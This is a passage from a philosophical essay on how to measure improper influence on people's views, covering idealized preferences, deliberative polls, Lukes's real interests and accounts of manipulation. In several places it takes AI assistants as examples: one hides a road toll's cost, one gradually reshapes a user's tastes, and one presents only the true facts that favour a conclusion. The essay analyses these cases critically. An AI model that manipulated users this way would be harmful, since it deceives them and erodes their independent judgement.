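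The ideal also depends on which version of the person the procedure starts from, and the assistant may already have changed that person. More information corrects a desire based on a mistake, but an acquired taste that involves no mistake may survive any amount of it. Suppose that improving the January self leads to 70, while improving the December self leads to 64 because a year with the assistant has made the person care less about quiet streets. The person is then only 2 points short of the December ideal. An assistant that changed someone's basic tastes could thus move the ideal closer to where the person already is, without making them any better informed. Using the January self prevents this, but it also ignores anything valuable the person came to care about during the year.

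Even a system that aims at the right ideal may lead people away from it. Carroll and colleagues examine a *privileged reward*, which scores everything by one chosen set of preferences, and list Yudkowsky's proposal as an example. Such a system tries to satisfy the ideal preferences whether or not the person comes to hold them. If the ideal Derek wanted the actual Derek to write poetry, the system would keep him writing it even if living as a poet made him hate poetry.

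### Many lives, one adviser

An ideal adviser has to know what each option would be like. This is easy when choosing an ice cream flavor, but some choices are between whole ways of living, and critics doubt that any one person could appreciate them all. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* argued in 1994 that this problem makes the approach unworkable. A description isn't enough to fully appreciate some lives, and living one life may make it impossible to experience another as the people who usually live it do. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society has to offer. Someone who has spent years as a film star in Los Angeles could move to an Amish farm, but couldn't experience life there as that person does, because they already know what the rest of society offers.

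The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forgetting it before the next one starts, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would help. Someone who suddenly remembered a thousand lives would be in an extraordinary state of mind, and it is hard to say why that state should have authority over anyone's choices.

Rosati's objection concerns the adviser's personality. A review of her paper in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service contrasts the choice between licorice and peach ice cream with the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness". Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change someone's palate, but choosing one of the two lives means developing or stifling certain sensibilities, and most people would already need to be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate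 both would have to be so changeable that they would have no stable personality on which to base a preference.

One reply is that the adviser needn't live the lives, and could work from a sufficiently detailed model of each. This assumes that a model can convey what a life is like to someone who hasn't lived it, which Sobel denies. It seems better to reply, more modestly, that few studies of influence need to compare every life a person could lead. To judge whether an assistant misled someone about a road toll, we need to know what they would think after seeing traffic counts, costs and the effects on their neighbours, and an ordinary person can take in all of that. But the objection still applies when an AI companion gradually changes what kind of person somebody becomes.

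### The order of learning

For a belief about a fact, the order in which evidence arrives shouldn't matter, because Bayes's rule gives the same posterior whichever piece comes first. Nothing similar holds for tastes. In Carroll and colleagues' cooking game, each onion moves a player's taste for onions, $\theta$, halfway to 1, and each dish served halves it. Take a player who starts at 0.5 and tries each job once:

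$$\text{onion, then serving: } 0.5 \to 0.75 \to 0.375$$
$$\text{serving, then onion: } 0.5 \to 0.25 \to 0.625$$

Both orders give the player the same experiences, but the first leaves the player preferring to serve and the second leaves the player preferring onions. Even if the player keeps alternating between the jobs, $\theta$ ends up swinging between about one third and two thirds, depending on which job came last, so there is no single answer to what the player would want after full experience of both.

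How people learn facts can matter as much as the order in which they learn them. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), pointed out that different ways of representing the same fact can have different effects on what someone wants. A patient might refuse an operation after watching a film of it but agree after reading the survival figures. Requiring the information to be vivid doesn't help much, since the film is vivid and might be the worse guide.

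Sobel's 2009 paper describes a kind of test that could reduce the problem. To find someone's favourite flavour of ice cream, a tester would have them cleanse their palate between tastings and would vary the order, in case that morning's toothpaste spoiled the first flavour. For preferences in general, one could imagine the person learning the same things in many orders and average the results, much as the Shapley value averages over orders of removing persuaders. This works for ice cream because the palate recovers. Where experience changes the person, averaging combines the verdicts of what are effectively different people. The two cooks average 0.5, which represents a player with no preference and describes neither cook.

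Yudkowsky treats this variation as something to measure. He uses *spread* for when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable and *muddle* for when they contradict each other, as with someone who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. He concedes that Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would probably design different AIs depending on how his education went. If spread and muddle are too great, he says, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

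That is sensible advice for a very powerful machine. A researcher can adapt it by reporting a range of reflective outcomes instead of the single figure of 70.

### Whether the ideal self speaks for the actual one

Loeb's two intuitions come into conflict as the idealization gets stronger. The more a person learns, the better informed their wants become, but the less obvious it is that the wants are still theirs. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel objected that full-information theories idealize away limitations that shape our ability to value anything. Someone who could grasp every symphony at a glance might not see why anyone would spend years learning the cello. Sobel also worried that an ideal adviser might see an ordinary human life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it was barely worth living.

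Railton's version answers part of this. The adviser recommends what they would want if they were about to become the actual person again, rather than what would suit them as the adviser. That protects the cellist if the adviser still cares about the actual self in the right way. Full information doesn't guarantee such care, and requiring that care would add another condition to the ideal.

Rosati also questioned why the informed self's judgement should have authority for the actual person, whose ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are part of their system of motives, so a full-information theory can take them into account. Yudkowsky's condition that people be more as they wished they were gives these ideals a still larger role, but it also takes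 the result further from the person as they are. If the invented person wishes to be more public-spirited, the ideal figure for the toll may depend mainly on how public-spirited we imagine them becoming.

Yudkowsky also measures this remoteness, which he calls *distance*. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky says that a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people predict one another badly and strongly tend to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". On this view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the person helping him should accept his decision.

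This is a good rule for anyone who wants to call influence objectionable. If an assistant hid the cost of the toll from someone who would have changed their mind on seeing it, it led them away from a short-distance ideal, and they can confirm this. It is harder to show that the assistant kept someone from the views of a much wiser self, since the accuser can answer any denial by saying that the victim isn't wise enough yet. The short-distance rule still relies on what people accept after an explanation, though, and a skilled persuader can affect that too.

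### Choosing the conditions of reflection

Somebody has to decide what counts as "informed and reasoning well", so the standard is less neutral than it sounds. David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that people who think value depends on desire can't justify idealizing those desires. He compares idealizing them to charging a watch's battery. We charge the battery because the time is independent of the watch and we want an accurate reading. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and we would have no reason to charge the battery. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to correct them first. Correcting them seems to assume that what is good for her is independent of what she desires.

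As Sobel reports it, Enoch argues that defenders of idealization can't justify it just by showing that idealized desires give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, because many theories could be built to give plausible verdicts. He also denies that idealization is supported by the fact that people ordinarily trust their desires more when they know what they are choosing. In his view, they do so because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that knowledge helps them detect what is independently good.

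Sobel replies that the purpose of idealizing is to give the person an accurate idea of what each option would be like. A desire for pineapple should be based on how pineapple tastes, not on a false idea of it. The ice-cream test fits this reply well, since its designers can run it without knowing which flavour will win. Sobel adds that philosophers who wanted to rig the outcome would hardly have picked an ideal whose results are so hard to discover. Enoch rejects this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

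Sobel's reply seems sound for information about the options, so "informed" is the easiest part of the reflection baseline to defend. The reply applies much less to "reasoning well and free of pressure". A person can know exactly what pineapple tastes like without being calm, coherent or less full of hatred, and without having grown up among other people. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that contribute to "niceness", but not a search for the most appealing trash-talk television. Many people would choose the same conditions, but partly because they approve of the results.

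Yudkowsky tries to let the person make such decisions. Extrapolating people's volitions should take into account only the desires they would want included, and the whole process should be able to rewrite itself if they would want that. But some initial process has to work out what they would want, and a different initial process could lead to a different rewrite. Yudkowsky notes that a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" could be a procedure that replaces a person, Fred, with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Fred would object, and most of us would agree with him, but we would be relying on a view about which changes preserve Fred.

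One response is to accept Enoch's analogy and treat ideal reflection only as a good way to detect something independent of it. This is straightforward for factual beliefs, because traffic counts can confirm that better-informed people make better forecasts. For preferences, it requires accepting that some things are good for people whatever they want, and saying what those things are. Gilabert, in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, defines people's real interests by goods they have reason to want even if they don't yet want them. On this view, those goods are the standard, and reflection is one way of identifying them.

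### Settling for a range or for agreement

Defenders might grant that there is no single ideal but say they don't need one. If three reasonable procedures put the person's ideal support at 64, 70 and 81, the person is 2, 8 or 19 points short, and nobody can say which. But all three figures lie above 62, so the assistant brought the person 12 points closer whichever is right. This reply works whenever the whole range lies on one side of the views we are comparing. If the procedures gave 48, 58 and 75, the person would have ended up 12 points further away, 4 points closer or 12 points closer, and we couldn't tell whether the assistant had brought them closer to the ideal.

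Such a range may be easier to obtain with a less demanding ideal. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories based on actual, informed and ideal preferences, and defends the informed kind. A researcher who asks only what someone would think of the toll after learning its cost has fewer conditions to argue about than one who also asks what that person would think if their character were perfected.

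Someone still has to decide which procedures count as reasonable. A sect might propose forty days of solitary prayer as the best way to think about road tolls, and if this gave a figure of 20, including it would end the agreement among the procedures. Excluding it requires a better reason than that its answer is odd. The procedures on the list may also all omit the same thing, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

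Looking only for agreement also leaves most of the questions people argue about unanswered. Carroll and colleagues' extension of Pettigrew's test requires every self a person might become to agree, so in Bob's case and others like it, only doing nothing passes. Yudkowsky's standard is less strict. He weighs the strength of preferences and does not require unanimity, so a strong, consistent preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. He also requires much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

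Smith hopes that perfect reasoners would agree about everything they have reason to do. Informed people who agree on all the effects of a toll still disagree about whether to have one, which looks like evidence against him. He can answer that they haven't finished reasoning, and since nobody ever has, no survey could refute him. But a measure of influence can't depend on an agreement that nobody has observed.

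A range of reflective outcomes therefore reduces the role of value judgements but does not remove it. It can support a claim such as "on every account of informed opinion we considered, the assistant moved this person in the right direction", which readers can check against the list of accounts.

### Two attempts to find out what informed people would think

Political scientists have tried to observe or estimate informed opinion. James Fishkin devised the *deliberative poll*, which puts a random sample of the public in better conditions for thinking. The organizers survey the participants, send them briefing materials meant to be balanced, and bring them together for moderated small-group discussions and sessions with competing experts. Then they ask the same questions again.

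In September 2019, America in One Room brought more than 500 registered American voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The participants and a control group that did not attend answered the same questions before and after the event. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reported large moves away from the partisan extremes. For instance, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%.

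The control group, like the 50 in the invented year, shows how much of the change the weekend caused, but it can't show that the participants moved towards what they would think under ideal conditions. To conclude that they did, we have to assume that the briefing was fair, that the moderators and the other participants exerted no improper pressure, and that a few days of discussion lead in the same direction as a few years would. A critic who rejects those assumptions could attribute the same drop of 40 points to the organizers' influence.

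In an earlier experiment, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) isolated the effect of the formal discussion in a deliberative poll near New Haven, Connecticut. The poll covered expanding an airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first, so each half could serve as a control group for the other at the midpoint. The formal discussion had a large effect on views about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about before, and only a slight effect on views about the airport, which was already a prominent local issue. The views of people who have argued about an issue for years may be harder to change, so the slight effect doesn't show that views on the airport were already close to ideal.

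Larry Bartels, in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), used statistics instead of a meeting. He analysed surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992, in which interviewers had rated how well informed each respondent seemed. In simplified form, his model gives the probability that respondent $i$ votes for a candidate as

$$p_i = \Phi\Big(\sum_k \big[\beta_k^{\text{full}} I_i + \beta_k^{\text{none}}(1 - I_i)\big] D_{ik}\Big).$$

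Here $D_{ik}$ records characteristics such as age, income and religion, $I_i$ runs from 0 for no information to 1 for full information, and $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability. The two sets of $\beta$ coefficients let a characteristic such as income affect informed and uninformed voters differently. After fitting the model, Bartels set $I_i$ to 1 for everyone and recalculated the votes. This estimates how each person would vote if they voted like well-informed people with similar characteristics.

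Individual voters' probabilities differed from their "fully informed" values by about 10 percentage points on average. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better. Scott Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) applied a similar method to policy opinions, using tests of political knowledge. His simulated informed public was more liberal on many social questions but more conservative about the size of government.

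These estimates assume that well-informed and poorly informed people with the same recorded characteristics differ only in their information. People who follow politics may also differ in temperament, trust or how much they have at stake, and teaching everyone else the same facts would not remove those differences. The model also doesn't identify who or what caused the gap. The 5 points for incumbents might come from their campaigns, the familiarity of their names, or a preference for the status quo. Bartels's well-informed respondents had mostly learned about politics from newspapers, broadcasts and the campaigns themselves, so the simulated electorate reflects whatever influence those sources had on the people who followed them most closely.

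## Lukes's real interests and the missing counterfactual

Deliberative polls and Bartels's model both start from what people tell an interviewer. Steven Lukes wanted to study power where those answers may be a poor guide because the powerful have shaped them. He set out his view in a 1974 essay, which *Power* (Lukes 2005) reprints almost unaltered with two new chapters answering his critics. A third edition followed in 2021.

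### Why observed conflict is not enough

Lukes argued against political scientists who identified power by seeing who wins disputes. Dahl had studied decisions in New Haven about urban renewal, schools and party nominations, and counted whose proposals succeeded. Different people won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that this method misses issues that somebody keeps off the agenda. But they still looked for grievances, open or hidden. If everyone seemed to accept the way things were, they wrote, a researcher could not tell whether the consensus was genuine, and the question was perhaps one for a philosopher.

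Lukes thought both sides overlooked the most effective kind of power. A ruler who convinces people that their place in society is natural or ordained by God doesn't have to defeat them or suppress their complaints, because they have none. Anyone who treats the absence of complaint as genuine agreement has ruled out manipulated agreement by definition.

Lukes needed a baseline because saying that A exercised power over B implies that B would otherwise have done, thought or wanted something different. When A and B are in open conflict and A prevails, we can assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. If A's power has prevented the conflict, we need other grounds for thinking that B would have wanted something else. Lukes adds that we must identify the mechanism by which A prevented the conflict.

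### Real interests and relative autonomy

In the 1974 essay, Lukes counts A as exercising power over B only if A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. He says the meaning of "interests" depends on one's politics. A liberal equates people's interests with the preferences they express in politics, and a reformist adds the preferences that the political system deflects or conceals. A radical, such as Lukes, holds that the system may have produced the preferences themselves, and looks instead to what people would want if they were able to choose, which Lukes calls their *real interests*.

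Lukes leaves it to B to identify B's real interests, "exercising choice under conditions of relative autonomy" and in particular independently of A's power, for example through democratic participation. This is meant as a safeguard, because if A could decide what B's real interests were, A could overrule B and claim to be doing B a favour, which Lukes describes as a licence for tyranny.

Lukes therefore makes two comparisons. The first is with what B would do if A had not acted, which is an absence baseline. The second is with what B would choose under relative autonomy. This requires A's absence and apparently something more, since a person whom A leaves alone may still be ignorant or controlled by someone else. Lukes acknowledges in a footnote that his account needs a sustained discussion of what autonomy requires.

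### Two steel towns

Lukes's best evidence comes from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), a study of why some American cities were so slow to make an issue of dirty air. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and were equally polluted, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. US Steel had built and dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it acted.

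According to Crenson, US Steel hardly had to do anything, because for years its reputation was enough to keep air pollution from coming up as an issue. When campaigners approached the company's executives, the executives agreed that pollution was terrible but took no position on controls. One campaigner thought an open fight would have achieved more. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

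East Chicago serves as a rough control group for Gary, but the two cities differed in their party politics, so we can't tell from this pair alone how much of the delay US Steel caused. Lukes notes that the larger sample supports Crenson's hypotheses only weakly, with most correlations between 0.20 and 0.40.

The case also doesn't clearly show that power changed what anyone wanted. The people of Gary may have hated the smoke all along and kept quiet because complaining seemed pointless. Lukes places the study on the borderline between controlling the agenda and controlling what people want.

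Even so, Lukes has to add conditions to say what the residents would have chosen. He thinks they would have preferred not to be poisoned, given the choice and fuller information, and if clean air had not meant losing their jobs. Removing US Steel would not by itself have given them fuller information. Lukes suggested in 2005 that it was in the steelworkers' best interest to have both work and clean air, which would require pollution controls throughout the country so that no town was at a disadvantage. A comparison of two towns can't show what people would choose in that situation.

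### Caste when control weakens

Most people would rather not breathe poison, but it is less obvious that everyone would choose equality if left alone. Lukes asks whether it is ethnocentric to assume they would. In the Indian caste system, people at the bottom seemed to sincerely accept an unequal order. Lukes tested this by looking at what they did when control weakened or a way out appeared. He drew on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea that a group's actions may reveal a different view of the world from the one it professes.

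M. N. Srinivas described how low castes could rise in a generation or two by adopting Brahmin customs such as vegetarianism and abstinence from alcohol, though this was forbidden in theory. Lukes recognises that people who climb a hierarchy may still accept it, but he replies that their behaviour contradicts the official doctrine that birth fixes a person's caste. He puts more weight on the mass conversions of Untouchables, who were at the bottom of the system, to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, all religions that proclaimed equality. In 1956, many became Buddhists, led by B. R. Ambedkar. Lukes also cites a study of a village where the cohesion of castes and respect for age and family status declined over five successive council elections.

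This is good evidence that many people were unhappy with their position, but it doesn't show that power had ever made them content with it. James Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that slaves, serfs and untouchables generally see through the ideology that justifies their position, and act deferentially because anything else is dangerous. He quotes an Ethiopian proverb in which a wise peasant bows deeply to a passing lord and silently farts. If Scott is right, the converts were acting on wants they had always had. But they may instead have been forming wants that power had previously kept them from forming, as Lukes's view allows, or Ambedkar's campaign may have given them new ones. The conversions would look the same in all three cases, so a researcher would need to know what people had said in private beforehand.

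Lukes accepts that evidence of this kind is never conclusive. Raymond Wolfinger raised a related problem in 1971. If a theory predicts that people left to themselves would rebel, and they don't, then either somebody's power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and their inaction doesn't show which. Lukes replies that power may be at work even where it is hard to demonstrate. That is true, but it gives us no reason to believe that power is at work in a particular case. For that we need evidence of the mechanism, and *Lukes on power* criticizes Lukes for saying very little about the social mechanisms that give some groups power over others.

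### When other powers remain

In the first published reply to Lukes's essay, Bradshaw argued in 1976 that removing A's power wouldn't show what B would choose autonomously, because B would still be subject to other powers. If we remove those too, we approach what Bradshaw called a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena". A person nobody had ever influenced would have no language and no opinion on issues such as air pollution.

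The missing counterfactual is a serious problem, as an invented example shows. A steel company dominates a town, and the local newspaper campaigns against smoke. The share of residents who want strict smoke controls depends on which of these influences are present.

| Condition | Share who want strict controls |
|---|---|
| Company and newspaper both present | 20% |
| Newspaper only | 45% |
| Neither | 30% |
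| Neither, but full information about health | 65% |

The company lowers the demand for controls by 25 points when the newspaper is present. Bradshaw's objection doesn't affect that claim, because the newspaper is present in both of the cases being compared. But it does refute the claim that 45% is what the residents autonomously want, since the newspaper's campaign accounts for part of that figure.

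Lukes could reply that he asked only for *relative* autonomy, but he would then have to say which influences may remain. Marxists have a theory that is supposed to answer this. As *Must Radicals be Marxists?* (1981) explains, workers in Marx's account develop class consciousness and new social practices together as capitalism runs into crisis, so they become autonomous at the same time as they gain the experience they need to judge it. When Bradshaw accused Lukes of using a Marxist idea in a very non-Marxist way, Lukes admitted that his view was "in a sense Marxist", because it relied on real interests, but he did not claim a Marxist's privileged knowledge of what those interests were. Marx's theory would not have solved the problem either, since workers may have their own bias. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* points out that people without property may have a sectional interest in destroying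 the system that deprives them of it.

### Who decides what people would want

Ted Benton argued in 1981 that Lukes does not really leave the decision to B. Since B isn't living under relative autonomy and may never do so, an observer has to say what B would choose under it. The observer also has to decide that these conditions, rather than others, reveal B's interests.

Benton saw a further problem, the "paradox of emancipation". Radicals usually want oppressed people to free themselves. If power has distorted what these people want, respecting their wants will leave them oppressed, but if somebody overrides their wants, they haven't freed themselves.

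Roberts, in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, argues that this tension explains why theories of false consciousness keep coming back despite repeated refutations. These theories are supposed to explain why people who could free themselves don't. The standard version, which he calls "worthless", holds that the oppressed misunderstand their interests because a distorted picture of society serves the ruling class. Roberts prefers a tradition that runs through Gramsci and Louis Althusser, which studies how institutions and everyday practices shape what people do. His criticism is strongest against theories that treat a belief's usefulness to rulers as a sufficient explanation of why people hold it. It applies less to Lukes, who asks for evidence of a mechanism in each case, though he doesn't always have that evidence.

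The paradox is also less severe if the distortion is only partial, and Lukes insisted in 2005 that it always is. He cites Martha Nussbaum's account of women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon stopped thinking that traditions of deference were good. These women seem to have changed their minds using their own judgement. But Lukes accepts that the example works only if nobody else was pressuring them, which is Bradshaw's problem again.

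A 1987 paper in *Inquiry* accused Lukes of paternalism. It argued that if we see people as deluded, we risk treating them as less than fully autonomous, and that despite Lukes's libertarian intentions, his theory still makes the social critic the best judge of what an oppressed group really wants. Lukes later replied to such charges that recognising a power to mislead people doesn't license anyone to rule them. John Stuart Mill thought that men had trained women to accept their subjection, but he did not propose to take decisions out of women's hands. This reply answers the fear of tyranny, but not the complaint that the critic claims to know people's interests better than they do.

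The *Inquiry* paper instead treated power as an unwanted intrusion on people's "formative practices", the activities through which they form and discover their interests. Only the people themselves could then say what those interests are. But if an influence is so successful that people welcome it, it isn't "unwanted" and so doesn't count as power, although this is exactly the case that made Lukes look beyond grievances. If we count it as unwanted because people would object to it on reflection or in other circumstances, we need a counterfactual after all.

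### Choosing after experiencing both

William Connolly proposed a different formula in 1972: policy $x$ is more in A's interest than policy $y$ if A, after experiencing the results of both, would choose those of $x$. Lukes quotes this with approval as close to his own view, but the two can conflict. For example, a woman has lived in seclusion and spent a year working outside the home, and her relatives have convinced her that such work is shameful. If she chooses seclusion, Connolly's formula counts that as her interest, while Lukes's does not, because her relatives' power may explain the choice. The choice of a woman who is free of such pressure but has never worked outside the home could satisfy Lukes's condition but not Connolly's.

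Connolly's formula is easier to apply to Gary, because somebody could live in a smoky town and then in a clean one. It works less well for a whole way of life, where the order of the experiences may change which one the person prefers. Adding Lukes's condition would exclude the relatives' influence, but would also bring back the question of which other influences to exclude.

R. A. Young objected in 1978 that people who are free of power may still act against their interests. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* answers that Lukes can allow this, since someone may freely do what they would rather not do. Lukes denies only that people can have interests that match nothing they would autonomously prefer. This saves the definition, but autonomy then has to include more than freedom from pressure. Someone under no pressure may prefer to live beside a smelter because they don't know that the fumes are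 toxic. To say that this is against their interests, Lukes has to count information as part of autonomy, which makes relative autonomy much more like the philosophers' ideal reflection.

### Analysis and critique

In 1997, Colin Hay accused Lukes of treating people as "ideological dupes" whose real interests an academic could discern from an ivory tower. He also thought Lukes had confused analysing power with criticising it. Hay wanted a concept of power that people with different politics could share, so that they could agree on who has power before arguing about whether its use is legitimate.

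In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) reply that no concept of power is politically neutral, including those that claim to be purely analytical. Their main example is Keith Dowding's distinction between power and luck. Dowding calls groups "systematically lucky" when the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. Capitalists, for instance, benefit because governments that want to win elections avoid harming business. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain governments simply by carrying on business as usual, and that calling this luck makes a political arrangement look like fate.

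They are right that a definition can remove awkward cases from view. But Dowding and his critics largely agree about what governments do and why, and disagree about whether to call it power. In the invented steel town, the company's director and an environmentalist could agree that the company lowers the demand for controls by 25 points, even if they disagree about whether this harms anyone. Hay is right that we can often separate the size of an influence from our judgment of it. Lukes's definition combines them, because an influence counts as power only once we have decided that it is against somebody's interests.

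### What Lukes changed

By 2005 Lukes thought this definition was a mistake. Power is a capacity, which its holder may never use, and someone can be powerful by advancing other people's interests. His essay had been about domination, which is only one kind of power. He also admitted that he had treated each person's interests as a single set, when they are of many kinds and often conflict.

Lukes also stopped claiming that there was one correct account of real interests. He now said that what counts as a real interest depends on the researcher's purpose, framework and methods, which the researcher has to justify. A researcher explaining why workers put up with capitalism might treat their material interests as their real interests, while one who follows Nussbaum might use the capabilities that people need for a fully human life. He also redefined false consciousness in terms of a power to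 mislead, which includes censorship, disinformation and making social arrangements look natural.

These changes still require a counterfactual, though a different one. If power is a capacity, we have to say what its holder could bring about in circumstances that may never arise. To show that someone has misled people, we need to know what those people would otherwise have believed, though we can at least check whether their current belief is true. Lukes and Haglund mention a campaign to repeal the American estate tax, which Republicans often presented as a way of helping small farmers. We can use tax records to show that the very rich stood to gain by far the most, but not to find out how many farmers would have supported repeal without the campaign.

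The capabilities approach makes one counterfactual unnecessary. Nussbaum considers the seclusion of women in parts of northern India incompatible with fully human functioning. If she is right, we can say that seclusion is bad for a woman without predicting what she would choose under relative autonomy. But we need a defensible view of what a human life should include, and we still have to show that somebody's power keeps her secluded.

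Gilabert, who defines real interests by goods that people have reason to want, makes a similar trade. He calls an attitude ideological if it is mistaken or misleading and helps to sustain a problematic social order. One of his examples is the belief that workers and employers bargain as free and equal parties. He does not require the attitude to have a suspicious origin, partly because origins are often hard to establish, so he needn't show what workers would have believed if nobody had misled them. But he must say how they would behave if they gave up the belief, in order to show that it sustains the social order. He also needs a standard of justice or well-being to call that order problematic.

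### What better evidence could settle

Suppose researchers could rerun the history of the invented steel town as often as they liked, changing one influence at a time and recording what people said in private. They could find out whether the company had kept people quiet, which would solve Wolfinger's problem. They could also find out whether people had accepted the smoke or only pretended to, which is what Lukes and Scott would disagree about. Both problems come from missing evidence. Real researchers can't rerun history, but they can reduce these problems by studying more towns, interviewing people in confidence, and looking for places where one influence suddenly disappeared.

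Support for controls among the residents is 30% when neither influence is present, 45% when only the newspaper is, and 65% when they are fully informed. The reruns would not show which of these figures reflects the residents' real interests. This part of Lukes's difficulty is conceptual, because Benton's question about why one set of conditions should count would remain even if everybody agreed on all the figures.

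He could avoid it by claiming only that the company lowered demand by 25 points. But in the company's absence, the newspaper raised demand by 15 points, so it changed what people wanted too. The sizes of the two effects are no reason to call one domination and the other journalism.

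## Judging the means of influence instead of the size of the change

Suppose the steel company frightened residents about their jobs, while the newspaper printed accurate reports about the smoke. Many people would then object to the company but not the newspaper, for reasons unrelated to the 25 and 15 points. A *process standard* generalizes this reaction. Under this standard, the test is whether the influence worked through deception, pressure or bypassing reason, regardless of how far anyone's views moved.

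Judging the means of influence is attractive mainly because it seems to need no baseline. A sports federation that finds a banned drug in a runner's blood disqualifies her without working out where she would have finished without it. In the same way, a made-up statistic is objectionable even if nobody believes it. The *Inquiry* paper defended people's "formative practices" against Lukes with a similar aim, but philosophers writing recently about manipulation have said much more about which means are at fault.

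### Hidden influence, faulty states and pressure

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same authors, adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting people's weaknesses as decision-makers. An app that detected when its users were lonely and tried to sell to them then would be a clear case. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and neither does someone who guilt-trips a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses such cases to argue that manipulation isn't always covert.

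Robert Noggle's 1996 account holds that beliefs, desires and emotions all have norms. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a person's attention if they dwell on something that matters little to the choice at hand. Manipulating people means trying to make their states of mind fall short in one of these ways, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. The account doesn't obviously cover nagging, because a parent who gives in to a child's demands for a phone may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. Noggle's later "Mistake Account" (2025) therefore adds a second kind of mistake, which is to act against one's own better judgement. The parent makes this mistake by buying the phone for some peace while still thinking it is a bad idea.

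Philosophers also disagree about whose view of the norms counts. A preacher might believe that the world will end on Friday and frighten his congregation into giving away their savings. He isn't manipulating them on Noggle's 1996 version, because he thinks their fear is appropriate, but he is on an objective version. Noggle's version is hard to apply to AI systems, since it is unclear whether a chatbot regards any state of mind as faulty. Michael Klenk's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, avoids this problem by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people reasons for what they are to do or think. A company that trains a recommender only to hold people's attention could be negligent in this way even if it doesn't want anyone to believe anything false.

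### Whether a baseline returns

"Bypassing reason" is hard to define. If it means that an influence never reaches a person's deliberation, it covers hypnosis and the subliminal advertising of popular legend, but hardly anything in ordinary life. If it means any non-rational influence, it also covers gruesome photographs on cigarette packets and wearing a good suit to an interview. One can widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but then somebody must decide which emotions fit, and that is very nearly the original question.

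So a process standard needs an account of good reasoning, which raises the same difficulty as the reflection baseline, though to a lesser degree. We can see that an argument is invalid or a statistic is false without predicting what the listener would have thought after hearing a better one. For plain lies, it is true that process standards need no counterfactual.

It is less clear that the other accounts avoid the need for a baseline. Robert Goodin's 1980 test depends on whether an interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it, so the investigator has to know what they would have willed. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they were "not initially inclined to do", which makes their starting point the baseline. To apply the Mistake Account, the investigator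 needs to know what the parent's better judgement was before the nagging began. If the nagging has changed that judgement as well, the parent no longer acts against it, and we would have to find some other mistake.

### When every fact is true

An influencer who only selects among true facts is a harder test. Suppose that six facts bear on whether a road toll will cut traffic. Three of them favour the toll, and each multiplies the odds that it will work by 1.5. The other three count against it, and each divides the odds by 1.5. A person who starts at 50% and hears all six ends at 50%. An assistant that mentions only the favourable three raises the odds to $1.5^3 = 3.375$, and the person's belief to

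$$\frac{3.375}{1 + 3.375} \approx 77\%.$$

The assistant has told no lie and applied no pressure, and the person gave every fact its proper weight. Susser and colleagues could still object if the assistant concealed the selection. But if it says at the start that it will present the case for the toll, it hides only the three facts it left out, and a person with no other source of information can't tell how much to allow for them. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is an even purer case, since he gets 30 innocent people convicted without lying to the judge or hiding how he designed the test.

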